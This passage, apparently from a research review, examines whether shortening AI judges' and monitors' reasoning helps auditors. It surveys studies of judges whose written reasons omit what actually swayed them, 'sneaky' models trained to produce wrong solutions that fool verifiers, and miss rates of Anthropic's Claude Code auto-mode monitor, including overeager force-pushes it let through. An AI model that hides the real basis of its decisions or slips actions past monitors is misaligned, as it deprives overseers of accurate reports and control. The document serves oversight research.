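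The larger study doesn't independently confirm the smaller one either. The two share three authors, and GPT-4o's shifts on the date labels are identical in both. *The Silent Judge* adds one newer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which also never mentioned a label. Its date shifts were 16 points on factual answers and 4 on stories.

### When the reasons come before the verdict

In both studies, the judge is instructed to give its answer first and its reason second. A judge that follows this order has already answered when it starts to explain, so the explanation can't have influenced the answer. There is therefore no particular reason to expect the explanation to be faithful.

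When a judge writes its reasons before its verdict, the reasons can affect the verdict. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) examines judges that fill in a reasoning field first, and concludes that the verdict only restates a decision already reached in the reasoning. By the time the judge writes its verdict, the alternatives may have almost no probability left, even if the judge seriously considered them earlier. The probability of the verdict is then a poor way for auditors to identify close cases.

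A judge may also decide before it writes its reasons. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that a simple probe can read a model's final answer from its internal activations before the model has written any reasoning. Pushing the activations in the direction the probe had found could change the answer. The model then wrote reasoning for the new answer, sometimes inventing premises and sometimes drawing a conclusion that did not follow. These were general models answering questions, so the finding may not carry over to judges, but it shows that writing the reasons before the answer does not guarantee that they determined it.

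*Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a swap test on a judge with a long trace. Its judges labelled 1,520 responses safe or unsafe. In some conditions, the prompt included a sentence about the consequences for the model under assessment, such as permanent shutdown if it scored low. One judge, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, writes a full reasoning trace. It labelled 33.1% of one set of subtly harmful responses unsafe without such a sentence, and 23.3% with a sentence that high scores would lead to wide deployment. A keyword search of its 4,560 traces from the three conditions with a consequence found no reference to the consequences.

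The shift of nearly ten points may not be strong evidence against long traces. It is the largest of many, and this judge's average shifts on the two safety benchmarks were only two to three points. On the second benchmark, the deployment sentence moved the judge's verdicts on the same kind of response slightly in the opposite direction. The judge also sampled its text at random, so some verdicts would have changed even without the deployment sentence.

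The count of zero is also suspicious. The keyword list includes ordinary words such as "consequence", "permanently" and "production", and it would be odd if thousands of traces about possibly harmful material contained none of them. The search may have failed to read the traces properly, and someone should repeat it before anyone relies on the result.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) provide firmer evidence in *Biases in the Blind Spot*. They had seven models write out their reasoning and decide on job applications, loans and university admissions. A program changed one attribute at a time, such as the applicant's name or religion, in up to 2,500 applications per attribute. Their method of counting mentions is also more useful than that of the swap tests above. They looked only at applications where the change flipped the decision, and they counted a mention only if it referred to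 the attribute as a factor in the decision.

Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when the applicant belonged to a minority religion. It cited religion in 12.4% of the responses where the decision had flipped. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it treated the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in the first and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the second. Each argument looks sensible by itself, so an auditor would have to compare the two records to see the contradiction.

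A swap test on 100 pairs can reveal a large bias but can't rule out one this small. If ten of the 100 pairs change at random, a net shift of about three points in either direction is not unusual. In the earlier swap tests, Marioriyad and colleagues found gender shifts of between −6 and +4 points and concluded that their judges were effectively insensitive to gender. Arcuschin and colleagues, with many more cases, found significant gender effects of about 1.5 to 6 points, all in favour of women.

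The written reasoning also named most of the factors under consideration. Before looking for hidden biases, Arcuschin and colleagues discard any factor that a model routinely cites. On the loan task, this filter removed 97.0% of the candidate factors for QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason, and 97.2% for its ordinary counterpart, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, so training a model to reason did not increase the share of factors it routinely cited.

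The choice of model made a bigger difference. One race-related factor appeared in 6% of GPT-4.1's ordinary responses and 67.5% of Grok 4.1 Fast's, though some of Grok's mentioned it only to dismiss it as irrelevant. If disclosure depends this much on the model, replacing a judge could reduce disclosure more than shortening its reasoning would.

Reasoning may still reduce a bias that doesn't appear in it, as tests by Jayarao and colleagues suggested. Arcuschin and colleagues also found smaller hiring biases than earlier work on the same applications did, and they connect this difference with evidence that written reasoning weakens such biases.

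### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

A swap test works only for an influence that someone has thought of. Another approach is to compare the judge's reasons with those that people gave for the same choice. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this with HelpSteer3, a dataset in which experts chose between two answers and explained why. The paper counted a judge's critique as sound if the main points were close enough to the expert's.

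Gemini 2.5 Pro gave flawed critiques for 26% of its correct preferences, Claude 3.7 Sonnet for 34%, and a 7-billion-parameter generative reward model for 44%. When the same researchers tested models on mathematics, correct answers very rarely came with invalid reasoning, as expected given that math problems have far more possible answers than preference judgments do.

In one of their examples, the judge compares two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. It correctly prefers answer A and praises its structure, but says both answers are factually correct. The human critique is that answer B contains historical errors. An auditor who relied on the judge's critique would agree with the verdict but also believe B's errors.

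Having a second model check the critiques may not solve the problem. The researchers labelled 49 critiques by hand as sound or flawed. Gemini 2.5 Pro classified 36 of them correctly when it read them unaided, and 45 when it could compare their main points with an expert's critique. GPT-4o mini got only 13 right unaided. The sample is small, but it suggests that a record of reasoning is much easier to audit when the auditor has an independent set of reasons to compare it with.

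Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, turned this kind of comparison into a score called rationale consistency. They belong to the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba, as does the first group's own Qwen-Character team. They used GPT-5 to split each HelpSteer3 explanation into separate reasons, keeping those based on evidence and dropping general remarks. The judge lists its own reasons in order of importance before giving its verdict. Another model then gives each pairing of human reason *i* and judge's reason *j* a score *s*(*i*, *j*) between 0 and 1. For one case, the result is

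max over π of Σ *s*(*i*, *j*) / number of human reasons,

where π is a way of pairing the reasons that uses each one at most once. Rationale consistency is the average over all cases. The pairing rule stops a judge from earning credit for several human reasons with one broad statement such as "B follows the instructions better".

In one case, a user wants advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100, which the annotators took to mean characters. The expert prefers answer B and gives four points:

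- Answer A never names the product.
- A uses hashtags, which don't suit an advertisement.
- A exceeds the limit.
- B leaves out the idea of playing in advance, which the user had asked for.

OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both chose B. o3 made three of the four points, for a score of 0.75, while o3-mini made none and scored 0. o3-mini praised B's emoji, its clearly labelled options and its heading, which describes the ads as under 100 characters. It accepted the heading without checking whether either answer kept to that limit.

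An auditor could confirm in seconds that B has the emoji, labels and heading o3-mini mentions, but this would reveal almost nothing about whether B is better. By contrast, counting the characters would expose a mistake in o3's point about the limit.

Every judge listed the same fixed number of reasons, for example five. Even so, o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower than o3's, although their verdicts were about equally accurate. A short record can therefore contain the reasons an auditor needs, if the judge has found them. The format somewhat limits the score, since a judge that gives five reasons can match at most five of seven human ones, but that alone does not explain why the best of 19 models reached only about 0.4.

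Rationale consistency measures whether a judge's reasons resemble people's reasons, so it complements a swap test but can't replace one. A high score doesn't prove that the stated reasons are the real ones, because a judge could choose the lawyer's summary for its label and then list five reasons that any expert would endorse. Nor does a low score prove that the judge reasoned badly, since a valid point that the expert left out adds nothing to the score.

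### What training does to the reasons

Wang, Liu and colleagues also trained judges with two rewards. The first was 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The second multiplied that number by a score for the judge's reasons, so a judge received no reward for good reasons if its verdict was wrong. The reasons score counts matches with a human expert's reasons and gives more credit to matches that come early in the judge's list. If the expert gave four reasons and the judge's first and second reasons match, the score is (1 + 1) / 4 = 0.5. If the judge's first and third reasons match, the score is (1 + 2/3) / 4, or about 0.42.

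| Measure | Before training | Verdict rewarded | Verdict and reasons rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale consistency, HelpSteer3 | 25.1% | 21.1% | 37.2% |
| Rationale consistency, creative writing | 23.9% | 16.8% | 25.3% |
| Reasons that praise one answer without a comparison | 17.8% | 62.0% | 0.05% |

Neither reward included a length penalty. The judge's reasons got worse because it wasn't rewarded for them, and vague statements such as "the code has a logical error" replaced statements that located the error. The contract example lost its admission for the same reason, although there the judge was also penalized for every token. A developer who tracked only the verdict reward would have missed the change, because that reward rose almost identically in both training runs.

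Rewarding the reasons also made the verdicts more accurate. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons, the larger of two judges scored 82.0% with this reward and 75.7% with the verdict reward alone. But the improvement in the reasons transferred poorly. On creative writing, which a different group of people had annotated, rationale consistency was only 1.4 points higher after training than before.

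The researchers also tried rewarding only the reasons. The judge then gave verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning, so its lists of reasons, even when they looked human, no longer explained its decisions.

Longer explanations also had problems. Wang, Wang and colleagues first rewarded their judge for the share of the expert's points that it covered. The judge learned to produce too many critiques, and its benchmark results fell. They switched to a score that also penalised irrelevant points, but late in a long training run the judge began to repeat identical critiques and its responses became very long. In each case, the extra text would have taken an auditor longer to read without adding anything to check.

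### Fixing the evidence before the preference

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, try to prevent invented justifications by changing the order of work. Their method, Proof-Before-Preference, has three steps:

1. The judge writes notes on each summary's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, and supports every note with a quotation or a reference to a specific passage. It gives no scores and no verdict.
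2. The notes become fixed. The judge gives each summary a score from 0 to 5 on each criterion, using only the notes.
3. The scores are added up to produce the verdict, with one sentence of justification that refers to the notes.

They compared this with a brief judge, which gives a verdict and two to four sentences of explanation, and a structured judge, which is told to consider the same four criteria. In most tests, the two summaries were paraphrases by the same language model, but labels attributed one to a language model and the other to a traditional program. Two people who looked at 100 pairs called 94 and 92 of them ties. The table shows the verdicts of one judge, Gemma-2-9B, on 1,000 pairs, in the order tie / summary 1 / summary 2.

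| Method | No labels | Labels | Labels exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 0 / 540 / 460 | 0 / 1,000 / 0 | 0 / 800 / 200 |
| Structured | 840 / 97 / 63 | 215 / 680 / 105 | 210 / 683 / 107 |
| Proof-Before-Preference | 937 / 34 / 29 | 925 / 39 / 36 | 923 / 39 / 38 |

The labels clearly disturbed the first two methods and hardly affected the third. It is less clear why the judge favoured summary 1. If it had preferred the label "language model", exchanging the labels should have moved its verdicts towards summary 2, but it continued to favour summary 1. A swap test alone would show almost no shift for the structured judge (680 against 683). Only the comparison with unlabelled pairs shows that the labels had turned hundreds of ties into preferences. An auditor should therefore run the judge without labels as well as with the labels exchanged.

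In another test, the five judges were given false labels and then the true ones. They changed 76–85% of their verdicts with the brief and structured methods, and 5–22% with Proof-Before-Preference.

Structured prompts that didn't fix the evidence sometimes did worse than brief ones. When Tapwal and colleagues padded one summary with redundant text, 48–70% of the structured judges' explanations described the padding as a merit, compared with 30–55% for the brief judges and 15–26% for Proof-Before-Preference. A set of criteria may give a judge more ways to justify a preference. However, the structured prompt printed in the paper asks for the verdict before the explanation, so this is not a fair test of reasoning that comes before the verdict.

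Tapwal and colleagues tested Proof-Before-Preference only on summaries and only with small judges, five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They report no confidence intervals. Much of the method's stability comes from calling ties, which is right for near-identical summaries but would be wrong if one summary were clearly better, and they do not report its accuracy on such pairs. The judge also sees the labels while it writes its notes, so a label could still affect which passages it quotes.

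The record is longer than a brief rationale, with at least eight notes and eight scores for each verdict, and the researchers did not measure the extra cost. But an auditor does not have to read all of it, because a program can confirm that each quotation appears in the source, and a person can go directly to the criterion that decided the result. In the contract example, the decisive note would quote "30 days" from clause 9 and "60 days" from summary B. Whether auditors find more errors this way is untested.

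### How much is there to lose?

Even if long explanations are unfaithful too, shortening them can remove admissions of bias that the longer text would have contained. Suppose dates decide 150 of a judge's 1,000 verdicts, the minimum needed to produce a 30-point shift. If dates never appear in the judge's explanations at any length, cutting those explanations from a page to a sentence loses no admissions. If the influence is acknowledged in 60% of the full traces for those 150 verdicts but in none of the short rationales, the cut loses 90 admissions.

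None of these studies measured both numbers for the same judge. Outside judging, models in *Lie to Me* acknowledged hints far more often in their reasoning traces than in their answers, although Anthropic's earlier study found that traces often omit hints too. The swap tests show that brief rationales already disclose influences poorly, so shortening them further probably loses little disclosure, but the tests don't support deleting the reasoning trace.

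An auditor can also detect some biases that a judge's reasoning doesn't mention. Swapping the dates on all 1,000 cases takes 1,000 more verdicts without reasoning, and it exposes the bias whether or not the judge would have mentioned it. Someone has to think of testing dates first, but they may not need to read the judge's reasoning to do so. Arcuschin and colleagues have a model propose candidate factors from the applications alone. When they planted biases in a model and told it to keep them out of its reasoning, their tests found 85% of the biases. The method suits structured cases with attributes that a program can edit, and would be harder to apply to an agent's long session.

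A stated reason can be useful even when it is not the real one. If a judge rejects an advertisement for exceeding 100 characters, an auditor can count the characters to check that claim, even if a label actually decided the verdict. A few specific reasons with quoted evidence may therefore be more useful for finding wrong verdicts than a long explanation, which might also persuade a reader to accept a mistake. Stated reasons are not enough to find correct verdicts reached in the wrong way unless the auditor also runs the judge a second time.

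When auditors look for wrong verdicts, keeping details such as "clause 9 gives 30 days" may matter more than how many words are cut. To measure directly how often shortening removes a judge's admission of what influenced its verdict, researchers could run a swap test on one judge at several reasoning lengths, keep both the trace and the rationale, and count mentions of what was swapped only in cases where the swap changed the verdict.

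## Studies of people reading AI reasoning

Reading time limits how many of an evaluator's records an auditor can check. Yuan and colleagues' text judge wrote about 660 tokens per assessment on one test. At 0.75 words per token and 240 words a minute, reading 100 such assessments takes almost three and a half hours, while reading 100 records of 75 tokens takes about 23 minutes. An auditor can read nearly nine times as many of the short records in the same time, but each one contains less information.

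Auditors also have to look things up. The number of wrong verdicts they find is roughly

time available / (reading time + checking time per case) × share of verdicts that are wrong × share of those that the auditor recognises.

If auditors only read, they would find more errors in the same amount of time with short records than with long ones, provided they recognised more than 11% as many errors per case. If they also spent one minute checking each case, the threshold would be 40%, and with five minutes it would be 74%.

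None of the experiments below measured how recognition changes with the length of an evaluator's record. Only *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) showed people an AI evaluator's verdicts and varied what came with them. Studies of model-written critiques are close, since a critic is also an evaluator, but they measured how well people found faults in the work rather than in the critic's verdicts. The other experiments used other kinds of explanation, mostly solutions to maths problems and justifications of quiz answers.

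### Longer explanations and confidence

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) ran experiments with 301 participants, 179 of whom saw explanations of different lengths. Each participant read an AI's answers to 40 questions and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The long explanations had a median length of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. A third version, nine words long, gave only the answer and the model's confidence in it.

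People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in those with none, and more confident still when the explanations were long. But they got no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this by the probability that a participant rated a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 0.5 for someone guessing. The average was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with short, nine-word ones, a difference that is probably due to chance.

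The models' internal probabilities scored about 0.75 to 0.78 on the same measure, so they contained useful information that the explanations didn't convey. Participants did better when the explanations used wording that matched those probabilities, such as "I am not sure" or "I am somewhat sure". A few words that accurately reflect the model's confidence may therefore help an auditor more than a longer explanation.

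The models in this study are old, and most participants knew too little about the subjects to judge the explanations. Participants who were given quiz questions were also told not to look up the answers. An auditor who has the contract open can check a stated reason against it. The study is therefore better evidence that longer explanations persuade people than that the added length is useless for checking.

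Studies of explanations in general also suggest that people's confidence is hard to correct. In the fact-checking experiment from *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people given retrieved evidence or explanations averaged over 60% confidence in their wrong judgments, and the time they spent barely correlated with their accuracy. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared four explanation conditions on two datasets and found no evidence that the type of explanation substantially changed how well people's confidence tracked their accuracy.

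### An evaluator's verdict, with and without its reasons

Jain and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, built a fact-checker that rates single sentences from Gemini's answers. It separates a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects quotations, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and took the most common verdict, which was right 87.7% of the time. They used the share of runs that agreed with that verdict as a measure of confidence. On the 280 sentences where that share was 62% or lower, the fact-checker was right only 60.5% of the time. An auditor would probably start with low-confidence cases like these.

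Ten separate groups, averaging 72 people each, rated 280 doubtful sentences while seeing different parts of the fact-checker's record. People without any help were right 69.3% of the time, compared with 73.3% for people who saw the search results and quotations but no reasoning or verdict. No other version of the record produced a statistically significant improvement.

When the fact-checker was right, people who saw its full record of evidence, reasoning and verdicts were right 86% of the time, compared with 79.3% for those who saw only the evidence and 71.3% for those without help. When the fact-checker was wrong, people with the full record did significantly worse than people without help, who were right 61.5% of the time. Those who saw only the evidence were right 64.0% of the time. Seeing only the verdict caused no statistically significant harm, so the reasoning may have made wrong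 verdicts more persuasive.

This is the most direct evidence available about auditors, and it counts against the assumption that more of an evaluator's reasoning is always better. It doesn't isolate the effect of length, because the versions also differed in content. It still suggests that a developer who shortens a record should keep the quoted evidence, as Proof-Before-Preference does, and cut the argument first. Shorter reasoning would also have saved participants only part of their time, because they spent about four minutes on each rating (about 14 an hour) and reading 660 tokens takes two minutes.

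The benefit disappeared with practice. In a later round, people from the same pool were more accurate without help, scoring 82.7% on the full set of sentences compared with 75.1% at the start. Showing them the evidence no longer improved their ratings of doubtful sentences, and showing them the full record with its verdict and confidence made those ratings worse. A format that helps new auditors may therefore hinder experienced ones.

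Critiques give people a specific fault to look for. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) provided early evidence that critiques help people find flaws. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), people reviewing code wrote substantially more comprehensive critiques with help from CriticGPT, a model trained to find bugs. CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist, but people working with it made this mistake less often than CriticGPT did alone. According to *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), CriticGPT's critiques won 63% of comparisons with human ones on code with naturally occurring errors.

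Those results come from outdated models, but critiques probably still help because a reviewer can check the line of code they point to. A critique is less useful for finding what the evaluator missed. If a monitor failed to detect that a command would delete other people's branches, even a long record won't direct a reviewer to that problem.

### Finding planted errors

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, planted errors in explanations and asked people to find them. They analysed results from 125 undergraduates, who each read ten solutions to school maths problems with no time limit. Each solution had four to seven steps, and nine of the ten contained an error. Each participant saw one of four layouts of the same reasoning.

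| Layout | Solutions judged correctly | Faulty step located | Mean time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 s |
| Highlighted text, one step at a time | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 s |
| Lines of pseudocode | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 s |
| Diagram of linked steps | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 s |

People were more accurate with each interactive layout than with plain text, and these differences were statistically significant, but the differences in time were not. The interactive layouts also added a summary of the figures in the question, so people did better with slightly more on the screen. Numbering the steps and putting the source beside them might help an auditor more than deleting half the text.

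Someone who called every solution wrong would have scored 90% for accuracy, more than any group did, so the scores mainly reflect errors that people missed and provide little information about false alarms. False alarms matter in auditing because most of an evaluator's verdicts are likely to be right, and an auditor who challenged all of them would be no use. The paper also reports the same overall test statistic for accuracy, error location and time, which is probably a copying mistake, although its separate comparisons with plain text do differ.

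The researchers used explanations of maths answers and did not vary their length. Still, people reading plain text failed to locate about a third of the faulty steps in very short solutions, even with no time limit. Auditors with hundreds of records to read would probably miss a larger share.

### Can readers tell which steps mattered?

It is harder to spot a verdict reached for a bad reason, because the reader has to work out which parts of the text influenced the result. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested this on reasoning traces for school maths problems. The researchers deleted one sentence from a trace, had the model continue from the edited text, and checked whether the meaning of a later sentence changed. Participants then had to pick the influential sentence from four candidates, and were even shown how the later sentence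 would begin without it.

The 80 participants answered 50 questions each and were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Nobody reached 50%. Spending longer on a question didn't help, and neither did a background in science or experience with AI. On the 25 questions where at least half of the participants agreed on an answer, that answer was right 40% of the time.

One question shows why the task was so hard. It describes a runner who does several 60-metre sprints, and the later sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The right answer was the earlier sentence in which the model says it will break the problem down step by step, but a reader would naturally pick the one that gives the distance. The model did not need that sentence because the distance was also in the question.

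That example also shows that the result has limited bearing on auditing, because Levy and colleagues tested what shaped the next sentence, which may have little to do with what decided the answer. A reader could fail their test and still notice that a judge misread clause 9. But the result does suggest that if someone shortens a trace by deleting sentences that look unimportant, the remaining sentences may not show how the model reached its answer.

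Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the effect on the answer itself. They define a step's importance as

P(same final answer, continuing after the step) − P(same final answer, continuing before it),

and estimate each probability by having the model continue from that point 50 times. In one trace, two sentences both express a suspicion that something has gone wrong. One left the probability unchanged. The other, which led to the discovery of a sign error, raised it from about 52% to 94%.

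Only about 2% of the steps written by a small Qwen3 model changed the probability by clearly more than ten points. The readers in this study were language models, and they struggled too. The best untrained reader scored one-ninth of the maximum that measurement noise allowed. Training helped mostly with wrong answers. Of the 0.5% of steps that trained readers ranked as most important, 55–60% were consequential in solutions with wrong answers, compared with only 8–16% in solutions with right answers. An auditor could use trained readers to look for wrong verdicts, but part of their success may come from an easy cue, since the small model often produced its wrong answer abruptly in the last step.

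Du and colleagues also tried 100 cases from Scruples, the dataset of anecdotes about possible bad behaviour. Without a hint, 58% of the traces contained at least one consequential step. When the prompt suggested a verdict, only 15% did. In most of the hinted cases, no single step of reasoning made much difference to the verdict, so the trace contained no deciding argument for an auditor to find.

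Even a trace that affects the answer may contain a lot of text that doesn't. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues found in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) that models often settle on an answer well before they stop writing. Ending the reasoning at that point shortened traces by up to 55% with negligible effect on performance. The later text might still be worth keeping if it states the reasons more clearly than the earlier text, but nobody in these studies asked auditors which part they would prefer to have.

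### Training models to write for hurried readers

Developers can also train a model to write text that is easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first rewarded an OpenAI model only for correct answers to school maths problems. Its solutions grew longer, as it solved each problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate. Nothing in that training pushed the model to be brief, so even long reasoning can become hard to audit.

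The researchers' remedy has three steps, which they repeat for several rounds:

1. A much smaller model, the verifier, learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones.
2. The large model receives an instruction to be either helpful or sneaky. In the helpful role it earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role for incorrect solutions that convince it.
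3. The new solutions, including the deceptive ones, go into the training data for the next verifier.

By the end of training, contractors could judge the helpful solutions about as well as the original model's, and the answers were considerably more accurate. They were still less accurate than those of the model trained only for correctness, and the researchers call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax. The sneaky solutions became harder for people to catch as training went on, although that finding comes from a pilot with acknowledged design flaws.

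This older result is about maths solutions. Applying it to judges would require cases where the right verdict is known, and would reward arguments that help a reader confirm the verdict, even if they weren't the judge's real reasons.

### Having a model grade the record

Experiments with people are slow, so developers may prefer to have a model estimate how readable a trace is. In Emmons and colleagues' method, a rater model receives the question, the trace, the answer and a description of each grade from 0 to 4. For coverage, 4 means the trace contains all the reasoning needed, 3 most of it, 2 some of it with several important steps missing, 1 just a few relevant steps, and 0 none.

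They tested the rater on deliberately damaged traces. They began with a chemistry problem, rewrote a good trace in increasingly flowery or nonsensical language or removed parts of the derivation, and adjusted the instructions until the grades were what they expected. Then they damaged real traces automatically. Encoding the text, translating it into an invented language or replacing words with nonsense cut legibility to between 0 and 50% of the maximum. Removing paragraphs or an important step lowered coverage, often without affecting legibility.

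Undamaged traces from five models averaged 97% to 100% of the maximum score for legibility and 95% to 99% for coverage. The grades don't account for reading time, so a trace that tries three wrong approaches before the right one can still get full marks. The tests also did not establish that people find more errors in traces with higher grades.

In *C²-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) give a reason to be wary of high coverage grades. They removed some of the middle steps from 450 maths solutions in which people had marked every step as correct. Three models then used Emmons and colleagues' scale to grade what was left. The reference grades came from GPT-4.1 when it could also see the complete solution and the missing steps.

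| Middle steps removed | Reference | GPT-4.1 | o4-mini | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.47 | 3.82 | 3.75 | 3.90 |
| 30% | 3.06 | 3.74 | 3.63 | 3.86 |
| 50% | 2.44 | 3.39 | 3.26 | 3.67 |
| 70% | 2.17 | 2.95 | 2.91 | 3.29 |

All three raters graded too generously at every level of removal. With 70% of the middle steps gone, they still gave more than half of the solutions a 3 or 4. Their grades also fell too slowly, dropping by no more than half a point between 10% and 50% removal, while the reference grade dropped by 1.03 points. A developer who shortened a judge's reasoning and saw its coverage grade fall slightly could easily underestimate the loss. This may apply to Anwar and colleagues' compressed model, whose average grade fell only slightly.

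The references are a model's judgments, and people might have graded differently. Readers may also have been able to fill in some of the removed steps easily. But anyone who rates only a shortened text has to judge it without knowing what is missing. A developer who still has the uncompressed trace can avoid this problem by giving the rater both versions.

Mittal and Arike also had the models look for a single false step in a full solution. The models identified the exact step 56–68% of the time, but reported an error in 40–55% of solutions that had none. An auditor who used such a model to choose which records to read would spend many hours on records without errors.

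### An experiment that would settle the matter

To find out whether brevity helps or hurts auditors, researchers would have to give them the same verdicts with records of different lengths, a fixed amount of time and planted errors to find. They could start with a few hundred cases with known correct verdicts, and plant misleading labels or altered clauses in some of them so that the evaluator makes mistakes. That would be better than editing mistakes into its text, because those might be easier or harder to spot than real ones. About one verdict in ten should be wrong, and auditors shouldn't know how many. Some verdicts should also be right for the wrong reason, which researchers can confirm by removing the label and running the evaluator again.

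Each auditor would see one format: a bare verdict, a two-sentence rationale, a short record with quoted evidence, or the full trace. The researchers would excerpt the short records from the full traces to keep the verdict the same. Another group should read records from an evaluator trained to be brief, because training can change which reasons it gives as well as how many. This group would see only cases where both evaluators reach the same verdict. The researchers would count the wrong verdicts auditors find, the sound verdicts they wrongly challenge, and the verdicts they notice were reached through bad reasoning.

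In two hours, an auditor who spends a minute checking each case, plus reading time, could get through about 39 full traces of 660 tokens, including about four wrong verdicts, or 97 records of 75 tokens, including about ten. To detect a difference between auditors recognising 50% and 65% of wrong verdicts, a study would need roughly 170 encounters with wrong verdicts per format. That would take about 45 people reading full traces, and somewhat more because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other. Jain and colleagues' groups were larger than that.

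The auditors should then return for several more sessions, because the format that works best in the first two hours may not work best a month later. Participants in Jain and colleagues' study stopped benefiting from the evidence once they had practised, and people who approve requests all day tend to stop reading them closely.

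## What deployed systems spend and what they record

The developer of a product decides which records reviewers see, as researchers do in an experiment, but usually with cost and delay in mind. Anthropic has published error rates for both stages of the monitor in Claude Code's auto mode, so we can estimate how much its selective reasoning saves and how much reasoning it leaves for an auditor to read.

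### One token first, reasoning second

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced auto mode as a research preview in March 2026. Fixed rules let through the least risky actions, such as reading files or editing files inside the project. The monitor checks the rest, including shell commands and web requests. Its first stage is the single-token filter, which is instructed to lean towards blocking. If the filter outputs "yes", meaning block, the model rereads the same material with an instruction to reason carefully, and the second verdict replaces the first.

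Anthropic tested the filter alone and then both stages together.

| Test | Filter alone | Filter, then reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed (52 real actions) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data theft missed (1,000 synthetic attempts) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Adding the reasoning stage reduced false alarms and increased misses. The changes could only go in these directions, because the second stage can cancel a block but can't add one. It cancelled about 95% of the mistaken blocks and 11% of the correct blocks on real overeager actions, so it usually distinguished between the two. Anthropic also dropped the instruction to lean towards blocking, so some of the extra misses may be due to that change rather than the reasoning.

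The figures for real overeager actions are rough because they come from only 52 actions. A 17% miss rate is about nine misses, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. No whole number of misses out of 52 gives 6.6%, so Anthropic presumably averaged several runs. The synthetic attempts are a larger sample and show the same pattern.

Whether the reasoning stage is worthwhile depends on how rare dangerous actions are. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, then over 10,000 actions the stage prevents about 810 needless blocks but lets through one more dangerous action.

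### What the filter saves

Suppose each reasoned check takes 300 tokens. For 10,000 harmless actions, the filter writes 10,000 tokens, and its 850 false alarms lead to another 255,000, for a total of 265,000. Reasoning about every action would take 3 million tokens, about 11 times as many. At 100 tokens a second, the agent would wait more than eight hours in total, compared with about 45 minutes under the two-stage design.

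The two-stage design cuts cost by less than it cuts output, because the monitor also has to read part of the session before each verdict. If it reads 5,000 tokens each time, and a written token costs five times as much as a read one, the design saves about 21%. If the monitor can reuse its earlier processing of the session at a tenth of the normal reading price, the saving rises to about 68%. In either case, the second stage adds little reading cost because it reuses nearly all of the first stage's prompt.

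### What the misses leave behind

The monitor would miss about 17 out of 100 dangerous actions like the 52 in Anthropic's test. The filter would let through six or seven of these, recording only the word "no", and the reasoning stage would let through the other ten or so. About three fifths of the misses would therefore come with written reasoning, compared with about two thirds for the synthetic data theft.

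An auditor should first read the approvals that come with written reasoning, because the filter concentrates that reasoning where misses are most common. Suppose a log covers 10,000 harmless actions and 100 dangerous ones, which is probably a far higher share of dangerous actions than in a normal log. The reasoning stage approves about 820 actions, of which ten are misses, or one in 80. The filter approves about 9,160, of which seven are misses, or one in 1,400. Reading all 820 traces would take about 13 hours at 240 words a minute. Reviewing the filter's approvals from scratch, at a minute each, would take more than 150 hours and find fewer misses, even if the auditor recognised every one.

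In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the filter misjudged whether the user had consented. In one example, the user had said "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to the code) but hadn't mentioned force-pushing, which overwrites the shared history. In another, the user had approved a similar action earlier. Anthropic does not say how it reached this diagnosis, but the written reasoning probably helped, since a bare "no" doesn't show whether the filter detected a danger.

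After the diagnosis, Anthropic tried rewording the monitor's prompt but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Later improvements came partly from giving the monitor more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. Anthropic added this information after the safety company Apollo Research attacked the monitor with synthetic cases. The miss rate on these attacks then fell from 12% to 7%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

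### The records became shorter

Anthropic has changed the monitor since it published the two-stage error rates. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* says that in most sessions the monitor now scores each action on an internal severity scale instead of writing an explanation, so a blocked action carries only the fixed text "Blocked by classifier". The change applies from version 2.1.208, which Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.208* (2026) dates to July 13, 2026. In some sessions, a different model still writes a short explanation, but users can't choose which model they get.

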